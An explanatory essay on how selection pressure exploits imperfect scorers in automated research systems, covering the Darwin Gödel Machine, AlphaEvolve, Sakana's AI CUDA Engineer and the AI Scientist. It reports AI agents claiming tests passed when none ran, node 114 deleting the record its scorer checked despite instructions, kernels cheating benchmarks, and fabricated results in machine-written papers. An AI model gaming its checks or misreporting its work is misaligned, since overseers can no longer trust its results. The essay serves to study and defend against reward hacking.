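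The raters were human experts, so the problem is not confined to language models. A judge that perfectly reproduced the experts' ratings of proposals would have preferred the AI ideas. Among those ideas, the more exciting reviewers found the proposal, the less exciting they tended to find the result (a moderate negative correlation). Si and colleagues studied only prompting methods, so other fields may differ.

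AI ideas did better when they were selected by measured performance. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 training methods from 28 experienced human researchers. After an average of 6.4 hours, the automated researchers' best method outperformed the best human one on all seven faults tested. The comparison was uneven because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated researchers' best method was the top scorer of roughly 150.

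Language models make their own errors when they judge novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) gave several models a scoring guide, a research idea and the related papers. The models mostly chose the third and fourth of five novelty levels and avoided rating any idea as not novel, apparently because they could always find something new in it. A selector with this bias would be poor at removing ideas that repeat earlier work. Yang and Shi also cite a 2026 study by Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, in which experts disagreed with LLM judges that had rated machine-written research questions highly novel.

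*HindSight* (2026) gave research ideas credit for matching papers published later, within a 30-month window. Ideas that an LLM judge had rated as more novel tended to score lower. The judge favoured ambitious, broadly stated proposals over modest ones with a firmer technical basis. This is weaker evidence than an exact check, because a good idea, especially a revolutionary one, may not match anything published in that time.

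*HindSight* nevertheless suggests its own score as an alternative target for systems that generate ideas. A system optimized for it could score highly by proposing ideas that many researchers were already about to publish.

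## Programs selected by running them: the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve

Yang and Shi could count true hypotheses because other researchers had already run every experiment. A search that evolves programs can often get an equally reliable result immediately by running each program and measuring what it does. A program that sorts a list incorrectly fails the test, even if its code impresses a language model.

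Goodhart's law can still apply when programs are selected by running them. The selector no longer depends on anyone's opinion, but it does depend on tests that someone wrote, on records that a candidate may be able to change, and on arithmetic that may be inexact, and searches have exploited all three.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for practical software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system evolves *coding agents*, programs that use a language model to write and repair software. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and the code around it, which includes its prompts, tools and the order in which it works. The agent can rewrite only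 this code.

The archive starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The program tests this child on coding tasks.
4. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

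Almost any working agent is added to the archive, so most of the selection happens in step 1, when parents are chosen. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises roughly in proportion to its test score and falls with the number of children it already has. By that rule, an agent that solves 20 per cent of its tasks and has one child is about twice as likely to be chosen as one that solves 40 per cent and has four.

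Counting children steers the search towards neglected branches, as a novelty bonus would, but it doesn't measure whether an agent does anything new. A near-copy of a good agent has no children yet, so it gets the full benefit. The rule never reduces an agent's chance of being selected to zero, so the search can build on agents that scored badly. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their parents.

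The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported in software projects, and from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. To save money, Zhang and colleagues gave each new agent 10 tasks and tested it on more, up to 200 for SWE-bench, only if it did well. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original agent. The search did worse when the original agent made all the changes or when the program kept only the latest agent instead of an archive.

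Luck inflated at least one of the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine's success rate rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, but from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller. This is roughly what regressional Goodhart's law predicts, because a score based on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points and the search keeps the highest-scoring agent.

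The rest of the gain appears to be real. Zhang and colleagues also tested the evolved agents with other language models and on the benchmark that had not been used to select them.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the search | 20.0 per cent | 50.0 per cent |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 per cent | 59.5 per cent |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0 per cent | 33.0 per cent |
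| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 per cent | 28.9 per cent |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 per cent | 24.5 per cent |

The last two rows are the best evidence, because those tasks were not used to select the agent. A human programmer would also recognise many of the changes as useful. The evolved agents could view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best one.

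### The experiment on false claims of tool use

The language model in these agents sometimes wrote that it had run a set of tests and that all had passed, when it had run none. Sakana AI, which developed the system with a university laboratory, explains in its post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that these invented logs became part of the agent's context. The agent then wrongly treated its changes as tested.

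Zhang and colleagues looked for a remedy by running the Darwin Gödel Machine's search with a different score. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn one point for making no false claims and, only if it earned that point, a second for using its tools whenever it called the model. The final score was the average across the tasks, so the maximum was 2. To detect false claims, the scoring program relied on a record that the agent's own code kept of its real tool use.

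Two agents stood out after 150 rounds. Node 96 scored 1.67, and Zhang and colleagues judged its progress genuine but incomplete. Its lineage had first improved the record of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting claims that matched no real action.

Node 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the record the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave that record alone. This stopped the scoring program from detecting false claims but did not fix the underlying problem.

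A search that kept only the highest scorer would have discarded node 96 and kept node 114. Running the agents would not have prevented this, because the selector judged each agent's tool use from a record that the agent controlled.

The developers found the problem by reading what node 114 had altered, which they could do because the archive stores every change along with its ancestry. This works for 150 agents but would be much harder for a million, and it requires someone to recognise the harmful change among the harmless ones.

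The agents in this run could not see the scoring functions while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible, but they give no rates. Hiding a scorer has limits, since node 114 could still damage the evidence without seeing how the scorer used it.

### A good agent can have poor descendants

A benchmark score can mislead a self-improving search even when no agent has gamed it. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent which solves more coding tasks will also be better at improving itself, since modifying its own code is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing agents' scores with the best results their descendants achieved.

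They propose judging an agent by its whole *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. If S is the number of tests that the clade has passed and F the number it has failed, the estimate is

S / (S + F).

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 18 and 15. Agent B passes 24, and its children pass 33 and 36. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, which has the better score and the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, because B's clade estimate is 93/180, or 52 per cent, and A's is 63/180, or 35 per cent.

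The program chooses the next parent partly at random, because an estimate based on few tests may be wrong. For each agent, it draws a number from a distribution centred near the success rate of the agent's clade, and it picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is narrower for clades with more tests, so an agent whose clade has had few tests is sometimes chosen over one with a higher estimate. This happens less often as the budget runs out.

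The program also tests agents one task at a time instead of giving each new agent a full set of tasks. It adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, while a search that gave every agent 60 tasks could test only 13.

The table shows how well three selectors' estimates correlated with the best score among an agent's descendants. Estimates based on more tests count more in the correlations. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, is another system that selects by benchmark performance.

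| Estimate used by | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score thus poorly predicted its descendants' performance. The clade estimate's advantage is less certain on SWE-bench, where its correlation falls to 0.51 without the weighting, compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The clade estimate also uses more information than the others because it includes some of the descendants' results, although Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant to keep the comparison fair. For an agent with no children, however, the clade estimate is just the agent's own score.

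When each search ran 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7 per cent) and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32 (53.3 per cent). This difference is too small to establish which search is better. The difference in computing time was clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine using 1,231.

In a longer run on all 500 tasks, success rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. The resulting agent also solved 40.1 per cent of tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, compared with 34.8 per cent for the initial agent, so much of the improvement carried over to new tasks.

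The clade estimate would probably not have exposed node 114. Its children would have inherited code that lacked the record, scored equally well on the false-claims check, and raised the estimate for the whole family. Pooling descendants' results corrects for luck in one agent's score and for judging an agent only by its current score, but not for a flaw in the test that they all take.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

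Mathematics offers stricter tests than a collection of coding tasks. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves programs that construct mathematical objects or carry out computations. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, the code that scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve samples earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, and a language model proposes changes. The evaluator runs the new programs, and the best correct ones are added to the database. To keep the programs varied, AlphaEvolve can use MAP-Elites or separate subpopulations.

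In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems from the mathematical literature. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

For most problems that required a good construction, the programs AlphaEvolve evolved were search methods. The evaluator gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and scored it by the result. One call to a language model could therefore lead to millions of trial constructions. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of these calls, while its predecessor FunSearch used millions, but counting calls leaves out most of the optimization pressure. If 1,000 programs each try a million constructions, the evaluator has to be reliable across a billion candidates.

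That much search is harmless if the evaluator is exact, because the error in the earlier model M = G + error is then zero and a higher score always means a better construction by the chosen measure. If the evaluator is only nearly exact, a search through a billion candidates has many chances to find ones that it scores wrongly.

### Loopholes in mathematical verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues did find exceptions, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". The clearest example comes from the first problem they attempted, about how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the necessary areas by numerical integration, which samples the function at a limited number of points. Eventually AlphaEvolve always found a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

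As a simpler example, suppose a program estimates the area under a curve by averaging its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A curve with extremely thin spikes of height 1 at those points, and a height of 0 everywhere else, gets an estimated area of 1, though its true area is almost 0. This is an extremal failure because the estimate works for smooth curves, but selecting for high scores can lead the search to irregular curves where it doesn't.

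The error was obvious in this problem because other mathematicians had already proved that the quantity AlphaEvolve was trying to raise could not exceed 0.411. A similar loophole would be harder to notice in a problem without a proven limit.

Georgiev and colleagues propose allowing only bounded *step functions*, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. The area is then exactly the sum of the heights times the width of an interval, and functions cannot spike between sample points. They did not rerun this problem, but the same restriction had produced better bounds on closely related ones. The restriction repairs the selector by limiting the candidates, much as simple rules for flocks of birds left fewer ways to exploit CLIP than freely chosen pixels did.

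Checking a condition only at selected points leaves a similar gap. A function that must be positive everywhere can pass a test at 1,000 points and still be negative between them. Georgiev and colleagues name this as another source of leaks, along with unreliable answers from the cheap language models that some experiments used.

Even ordinary arithmetic can be a proxy. Computers usually store numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a limited number of digits, so 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3. A search for tiny improvements can therefore find rounding errors instead. For a problem about the last point at which a function changes sign, the researchers compared a fast floating-point verifier, which they call leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions. For a related bound on how densely spheres can fill space, they could define the verifier only by using fractions and extra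 digits.

Another way to close the gap is to prove that a small error doesn't matter. The *kissing number* is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, it is six. AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Its evaluator added up the overlaps between all pairs of spheres. Floating-point arithmetic often kept the total from reaching exactly zero, but a total below about 10⁻²⁰ was enough to prove that an arrangement with no overlap existed nearby.

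One problem was to arrange overlapping triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. The researchers calculated the area with a geometry library, then checked it by sampling points. The two methods are unlikely to share a programming error, so sampling can catch mistakes that rerunning the library calculation would repeat.

The strictest check came in a search over finite number systems for small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction. The researchers wanted constructions that worked for infinitely many primes, but an evaluator can test only finitely many. They asked Deep Think, a reasoning system, to derive a formula for the size of each promising set, and compared the formula with the measured sizes for several primes. In one three-dimensional case, another system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every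 step.

This worked only because the proof was fairly elementary. In four dimensions, the argument used more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof couldn't handle, and there was no exact formula to compare with the measurements, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand.

### Fast kernels that were not fast

Measurements of software speed can be wrong, even though speed is easy to measure. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolved *kernels*, small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions.

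Outside users soon tested the claim. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, one measured a threefold slowdown, and an OpenAI researcher attributed the problem to a subtle mistake in the code. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some of the kernels were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation.

Sakana AI acknowledged the failure in a correction at the top of *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, an article that originally reported the claim. The company wrote that the system could also find "novel exploits in the benchmark's tasks". It had made the evaluation and timing code more robust to eliminate many of the loopholes and was revising its paper and results. It apologised to readers for the oversight.

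The correction doesn't establish how much of the claimed speed-up was real. A larger study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, suggests that the problem is common. It had agents using three frontier models repeatedly improve code while seeing only a public set of evaluations, and measured the same code on held-back tasks. On kernels, 73.8 per cent of the optimizations raised the public score without any gain on the held-back tasks. On a second benchmark, for general algorithms, the share was 46.8 per cent.

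These figures include code that had only become too specialised for the public tasks, so they don't mean that three-quarters of the agents cheated. Longer optimization made the public score less trustworthy, with the share of false gains rising from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. Prompting the agents to criticise their own work reduced false gains on kernels by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some set-ups, but it had no consistent benefit on the algorithm benchmark and sometimes made the problem worse.

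### Hiding and isolating the scorer

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises AlphaEvolve users to keep the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model can't see, check that code outside the part AlphaEvolve can change stays the same, and test the winning programs on held-back data after the experiment. It also warns against enforcing a firm requirement with only a small penalty. If breaking a rule raises a program's score by 5 points and the penalty is only 3, the search will favour programs that break the rule.

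Hiding a scorer keeps the model that writes candidates from tailoring them to the scoring code, while isolating it prevents candidates from changing the code, data or records that determine their score. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studies agents that train machine-learning models and notes that such an agent can raise its reported result by compromising the evaluation instead of improving the model. Node 114 did something similar when its scorer was hidden but not fully isolated. It would have been better to keep the record of tool use outside the code that the agent could edit.

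Even when a scorer's code is hidden, each score it returns gives some information about it. SPOOF, for example, fooled image classifiers using only the confidence they returned. Hiding the code slows such a search but can't protect a flawed scorer indefinitely.

By contrast, Georgiev and colleagues in much of their work let the evolved programs call the scoring function as often as time allowed, because the programs needed this to search efficiently. This carries little risk with an exact verifier that the programs can't alter, because the only way to raise the score is to find a better construction.

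Held-back tests show whether a gain carries over to new tasks, but they may add little when the aim is to detect cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems in an environment that made cheating easy. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and held-back tests improved detection only minimally. Such a judge is useful for inspecting winners after a search, as long as its judgments are not used in selection.

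### Exact answers ranked by an uncertain score

Even when a program's answers can be checked perfectly, the score used to rank the program can still be a guess. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, evolved solvers for 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting the values, so a wrong answer can't pass as correct.

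The researchers wanted solvers that worked on large puzzles, but testing on these took a lot of computation, so they had to rank most candidates on smaller ones. A solver that is fast on 100 variables may be hopeless on 1,000. Language models therefore wrote 42 scores during the search, and the system combined them. A score's weight depended on how well its ranking agreed with the others, and that weight shrank by 10 per cent each round. A score that disagreed with most of the others got no weight.

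The researchers compared this consensus with fixed scores by recording the largest puzzle size at which each search's solvers solved more than half of 100 puzzles within a set budget. For the starting solver, that size was 453 variables.

| Score used for selection | New solvers tried | Largest size solved |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of scores | 166 | 1,280 |
| Consensus, without a model supervising the weights | 166 | 905 |
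| One expert-chosen score, first run | 166 | 2,560 |
| The same expert-chosen score, second run | 166 | 640 |
| One graded score written by a language model | 62 | 905 |
| Share of 320-variable puzzles solved | 62 | 453 |

The last score produced no progress. The researchers included it to show how a score can stop being informative, since the starting solver could already handle larger puzzles than the ones it was scored on. The expert's fixed score produced both the best result in the table and one of the weaker ones, so these few runs can't establish that a consensus works better. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra claim only that it gives a more stable ranking, which reduces the danger of gaming.

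They also note that its main weakness is that if most of the scores share a mistake, their agreement raises the weight of each one. The ensemble of three image classifiers had the same weakness.

### Valid results and worthwhile results

An exact verifier guarantees that a construction has the properties the verifier tests. A Lean proof can also cover infinitely many cases, so even a long search can't weaken its guarantee. Many open problems suit exact verifiers because their answers are hard to find but easy to check. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) builds a benchmark from such problems.

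The guarantee covers only the property that someone wrote down. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) stresses that AlphaEvolve did not prove theorems in its experiments. The mathematicians had to design scores that reflected the mathematics they intended, interpret the constructions, and prove that patterns in the test cases held in general. Georgiev and colleagues also warn that a search may drift towards stable but trivial solutions unless the verifier excludes them.

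Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem for AlphaEvolve, but in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scores that would guide it towards valid solutions. The most likely reason for the difference is that Georgiev and colleagues took their 67 mathematical problems from the literature, where other people had already stated precisely what counted as a solution.

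The literature had also settled, at least roughly, which numbers were worth improving. Even so, the results varied greatly in value, and the scores didn't reflect this. On one problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from about 0.380927 to 0.380924. The record is valid, but Georgiev and colleagues say it improves the bound "ever so slightly". On another problem, AlphaEvolve proposed a complicated construction that was not the best possible. The mathematicians simplified it by hand and found a better one, and Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's co-authors, wrote a separate paper about the result. AlphaEvolve's construction was valuable because it suggested an idea, but the verifier had measured only its size.

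When an open-ended system poses its own problems, no existing literature shows that they are worth solving. The system could keep proving new and correct statements, much as novelty search could keep finding new places for a robot to stop. A proof checker would accept every proof, so the system would need another selector to decide which results are worth keeping, such as a reviewer who reads the finished paper.

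## The AI Scientist and its automated reviewer

The AI Scientist is a program built around language models that produces complete machine-learning papers. Sakana AI and several university groups released it in 2024. Each run ends with an *automated reviewer*, a language model that reads the finished paper, scores it and recommends acceptance or rejection. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-ended loop in which the reviewer's scores help choose what enters a growing archive that later ideas build on. Jeff Clune, one of the developers, looks ahead to communities of AI agents whose discoveries build on one another (UBC, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, 2026).

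### From a code template to a reviewed paper

The 2024 version starts from a template, a short program that trains a small model and plots the results. It then works in four steps:

1. A language model proposes an idea and an experimental plan, and rates the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. Its prompt includes earlier ideas from the archive. A literature search then removes ideas that closely resemble existing work.
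2. A coding assistant edits the template and runs up to five experiments. If one crashes, the assistant reads the error message and tries again, up to four times.
3. The assistant writes the paper section by section from its notes and plots, adds references and cuts repetition.
4. The automated reviewer scores the paper.

In the full loop, the scores from step 4 can appear in the prompt for the next round of step 1. But Lu and colleagues generated the ideas in their experiments without waiting for reviews, so that they could produce many papers in parallel. The reviewer's scores therefore had no influence on which ideas came next. The researchers report that skipping the feedback did not lower the papers' quality, but they measured quality by the same reviewer's scores.

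A paper cost about $10 to $15. On one template, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the author, the system turned 51 ideas into 38 papers. Their average score was 3.82. The best paper scored 6, about the average human rating of an accepted paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that needs no template and writes its own code. This version explores a tree of experiments, in which each node holds a program and its results. The search has four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove parts of the method to see what each contributes. A language model chooses which working nodes to develop further and, at the end of each stage, picks the best one to carry forward. A second model, which can read images, sends unclear or misleading plots back for correction. Several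 selectors have therefore shaped a paper before the automated reviewer reads it.

### Agreement with conference decisions

The 2024 reviewer is GPT-4o with the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines and one example review in its prompt. It drafts a review and revises it over five rounds. The program collects five such reviews, then calls the model a final time to combine them as an area chair, the person who weighs a paper's reviews at a conference. The output includes a decision, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality.

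Lu and colleagues compared the automated reviewer's decisions with the published decisions on 500 papers submitted to the ICLR 2022 conference. A later article in *Nature*, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tested a newer reviewer built on OpenAI's o4-mini. The test used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and a separate set from 2025 that the model could not have seen in training. The human figures come from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, where two committees independently judged the same submissions.

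| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66 per cent | 73 per cent | 17 per cent | 52 per cent |
| GPT-4o, ICLR 2022 | 65 per cent | 66 per cent | 31 per cent | 39 per cent |
| o4-mini, ICLR 2017–2024 | 69 per cent | 65 per cent | 45 per cent | 17 per cent |
| o4-mini, ICLR 2025 | 66 per cent | 63 per cent | 52 per cent | 17 per cent |

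The last two columns are the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). Balanced accuracy combines them:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (FPR + FNR) / 2.

Plain accuracy is less informative because most submissions are rejected. A reviewer that rejected every paper from 2017 to 2024 would have been right 65 per cent of the time, the same accuracy as o4-mini on those papers.

The claim that the automated reviewer performs as well as people depends largely on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the rates of rejecting good papers and accepting bad ones. On the 2025 papers, these two rates are swapped between the human committee and the automated reviewer, which rarely rejects a good paper but accepts about half of the bad ones. This makes it a poor selector when good papers are scarce. Suppose a system writes 1,000 papers, of which 100 deserve acceptance. A human committee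 with the error rates above would accept 48 good papers and 153 bad ones, so 24 per cent of the papers it accepted would be good. The automated reviewer would accept 83 good papers and 468 bad ones, so 15 per cent would be good.

These rates also depend on a pass mark that the developers chose for human papers. The figures in the table count a paper as accepted if GPT-4o gave it an overall score of at least 6. When GPT-4o made its own decisions, it accepted only 4 per cent of the rejected papers but turned down 76 per cent of the accepted ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 would have accepted 95 per cent of the rejected papers.

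Lu and colleagues also compared scores in 2024. The reviewer's score correlated at 0.18 with the average human score for a paper, while the scores of two human reviewers correlated at only 0.14. They conclude that the model agrees better with the average reviewer than reviewers agree with one another. But an average contains less noise than a single score, so this comparison favours the model. If any two human reviewers correlate at 0.14, one reviewer's correlation with the average of three others should be

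0.14 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.14)) = 0.21,

slightly higher than the model's 0.18.

### A machine-written paper in human peer review

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers written by the second version of the AI Scientist to an ICLR 2025 workshop on disappointing results in deep learning. They picked three of the roughly 40 ideas the system had proposed, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea without editing the text or the code. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be machine-written, but not which.

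One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which placed it in the top 45 per cent. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it, as Sakana AI had planned from the start. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. The researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

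Because people chose the drafts, the result is evidence of how the writing system performs with human selectors and does not test the automated reviewer. It also shows a limit of human review. The researchers examined the successful paper's code and found that about 57 per cent of the test data might overlap with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. Neither of the two workshop reviews they published mentions this.

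Outside researchers found more basic faults in the first version. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. Four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. The system also labelled established techniques as novel.

### Flaws that human papers seldom have

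A test on human papers measures how well a reviewer handles the faults found in human papers. Suppose 1 per cent of human papers contain invented results and the reviewer never notices. Its measured accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point, well within the margin of error. If half of a machine's papers contain invented results, the same failure affects half of the reviewer's decisions.

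Signs of quality in human-written papers are also less reliable in machine-written ones. A person who submits a detailed table of results has usually run the experiments, but a language model can write the table without running any. A reviewer that rewards detailed tables may therefore judge conference submissions well and machine-written papers badly, which is the extremal kind of Goodhart's law.

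Lu and colleagues published one machine-written paper together with its automated review and their own assessment of it. The paper proposes to improve a *diffusion model*, which generates data by gradually removing noise, by adding a branch for fine detail. The code expands each data point from two numbers to four for this branch but uses only two of them, so the expansion achieves almost nothing. The paper also names the wrong type of processor and reports an increase in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement".

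The reviewer recommended rejection, with a score of 5. It sensibly objected that the datasets were simple and the method needed a lot of computation, but it missed the wrong processor and the false improvement. Lu and colleagues say it only partly identified the paper's real shortcomings, which take some knowledge of the field to find. The reviewer also complained about an "autoencoder aggregator", a component that does not appear in the published code changes.

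Selecting papers by the reviewer's score creates another problem, even if no draft is adapted to that score. If reviewer and human scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.18, the paper the reviewer scored highest out of 1,000 would lie 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on the reviewer's scale but only 0.58 on the human scale. Validation on ordinary submissions can't establish that even this weak correlation holds among the few highest-scoring papers.

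### Scoring, choosing and training

An automated reviewer is under the least optimization pressure when its scores are only reported. The *Nature* article uses the scores this way, to compare versions of the AI Scientist. Papers scored higher when newer language models wrote them and when the tree search ran more experiments. With recent models, the average score approached the borderline for acceptance at a workshop. Human workshop reviewers roughly agreed but were somewhat harsher. They passed one of three papers, all of which people had picked as the most promising.

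Choosing among drafts puts more pressure on the reviewer. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave six research systems the outlines of eight prize-winning conference papers and had each system write its own version of each. Of the 48 attempts, three failed and eight were too short. Three automated reviewers judged the remaining 37 papers through the review process of a conference for AI scientists, and ten were accepted. Agent Laboratory, another system that carries a project from topic to paper, wrote five of the ten, and The AI Scientist-v2 wrote none.

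Experienced researchers then wrote three reviews of each of the ten accepted papers. Every system's average rating fell between borderline reject and reject. The reviewers found invented or unsupported claims in 59 per cent of their evaluations.

Among the accepted papers, the overall ratings given by people and models had a correlation of only 0.29. With ten papers, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so we can't tell whether agreement was weak or absent. The correlations were much higher for soundness (0.77) and the importance of the contribution (0.84). The automated reviewers could apparently rank these papers on some qualities, but their threshold for acceptance was far too low.

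The human reviewers knew that machines had written the papers, which may have made them stricter. They also read none of the 27 rejected papers, so the study can't show whether the automated reviewers had at least picked the better ones.

Training a writer against a reviewer applies the most pressure, because each update moves the writer towards text that the reviewer scores highly. CycleResearcher's developers trained it this way against CycleReviewer, a model that imitates peer reviewers. Gaddipati and colleagues included a 12-billion-parameter version of CycleResearcher. It writes papers but does not run experiments, so any new measurements it reports must be invented.

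Human reviewers nevertheless found invented or unsupported claims in only 33 per cent of their evaluations of CycleResearcher's accepted papers, the lowest rate among the four systems with accepted papers. Its papers also did slightly better overall, and two reviews rated them a borderline accept. CycleResearcher may have made fewer claims that needed experiments, since some of the eight topics were position papers. Alternatively, its invented claims may have been harder to recognise, which training against a reader of finished papers would encourage. The published rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

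Other automated reviewers also evaluated these papers, so the study provides little evidence of how far CycleResearcher exploits CycleReviewer itself. Measuring that would require comparing CycleReviewer's scores with blind human ratings at several points during training.

### An audit of how two systems choose their results

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2 for four faults that leave no trace in a finished paper. It used an invented task that no language model could have seen in training. The systems had to develop a method for predicting the labels of rows of coloured shapes. A hidden rule determined each label. For instance, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

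| Possible fault | How the researchers tested for it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Each system picked 4 of 20 datasets, with coded names and the best known accuracy on each | A preference for datasets with high known accuracy, which were the easier ones, or for the first few on the list |
| Learning from test data | They flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels, so that accuracy well above 80 or 70 per cent would be suspicious | No use of test data in training, but both systems sometimes made their own datasets or used only part of the data without reporting it |
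| Misusing metrics | They offered several suitable metrics and varied the order | No deliberate misuse, but arbitrary choices that could depend on the order, and some unrequested substitutions |
| Selecting results afterwards | They examined how each system decides which experiments to report | Both systems favoured experiments with good test results, even when the training or validation results were weak |

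The last fault is the most serious for a system that searches. Suppose the AI Scientist tries ten variants of a method and each is truly 70 per cent accurate. On a test set of 1,000 examples, chance moves a measured accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 72.2 per cent, and the paper will report a false gain of about two points. More experiments produce larger false gains. This could explain part of why the *Nature* article found that a larger tree search leads to higher review scores, since the reviewer reads only the reported results. Across the six systems that Gaddipati and colleagues compared, more computing did not predict better papers.

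Luo and colleagues had a language model look for these faults. It was 51 per cent accurate when it read only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 per cent accurate when it also had the logs and code. The logs mainly helped it detect faults in how benchmarks, metrics and results were chosen, and the code helped it detect implementation mistakes. Liu and colleagues report 53.7 per cent accuracy with the paper alone and 81.5 per cent with the logs and code for a 2026 version of the audit.

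Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for machine-written papers. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. If a search starts selecting for clean logs, the logs will also need protection from tampering. The Darwin Gödel Machine's node 114 got a perfect score by removing the record that its scorer relied on.

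### Authors and reviewers from the same model family

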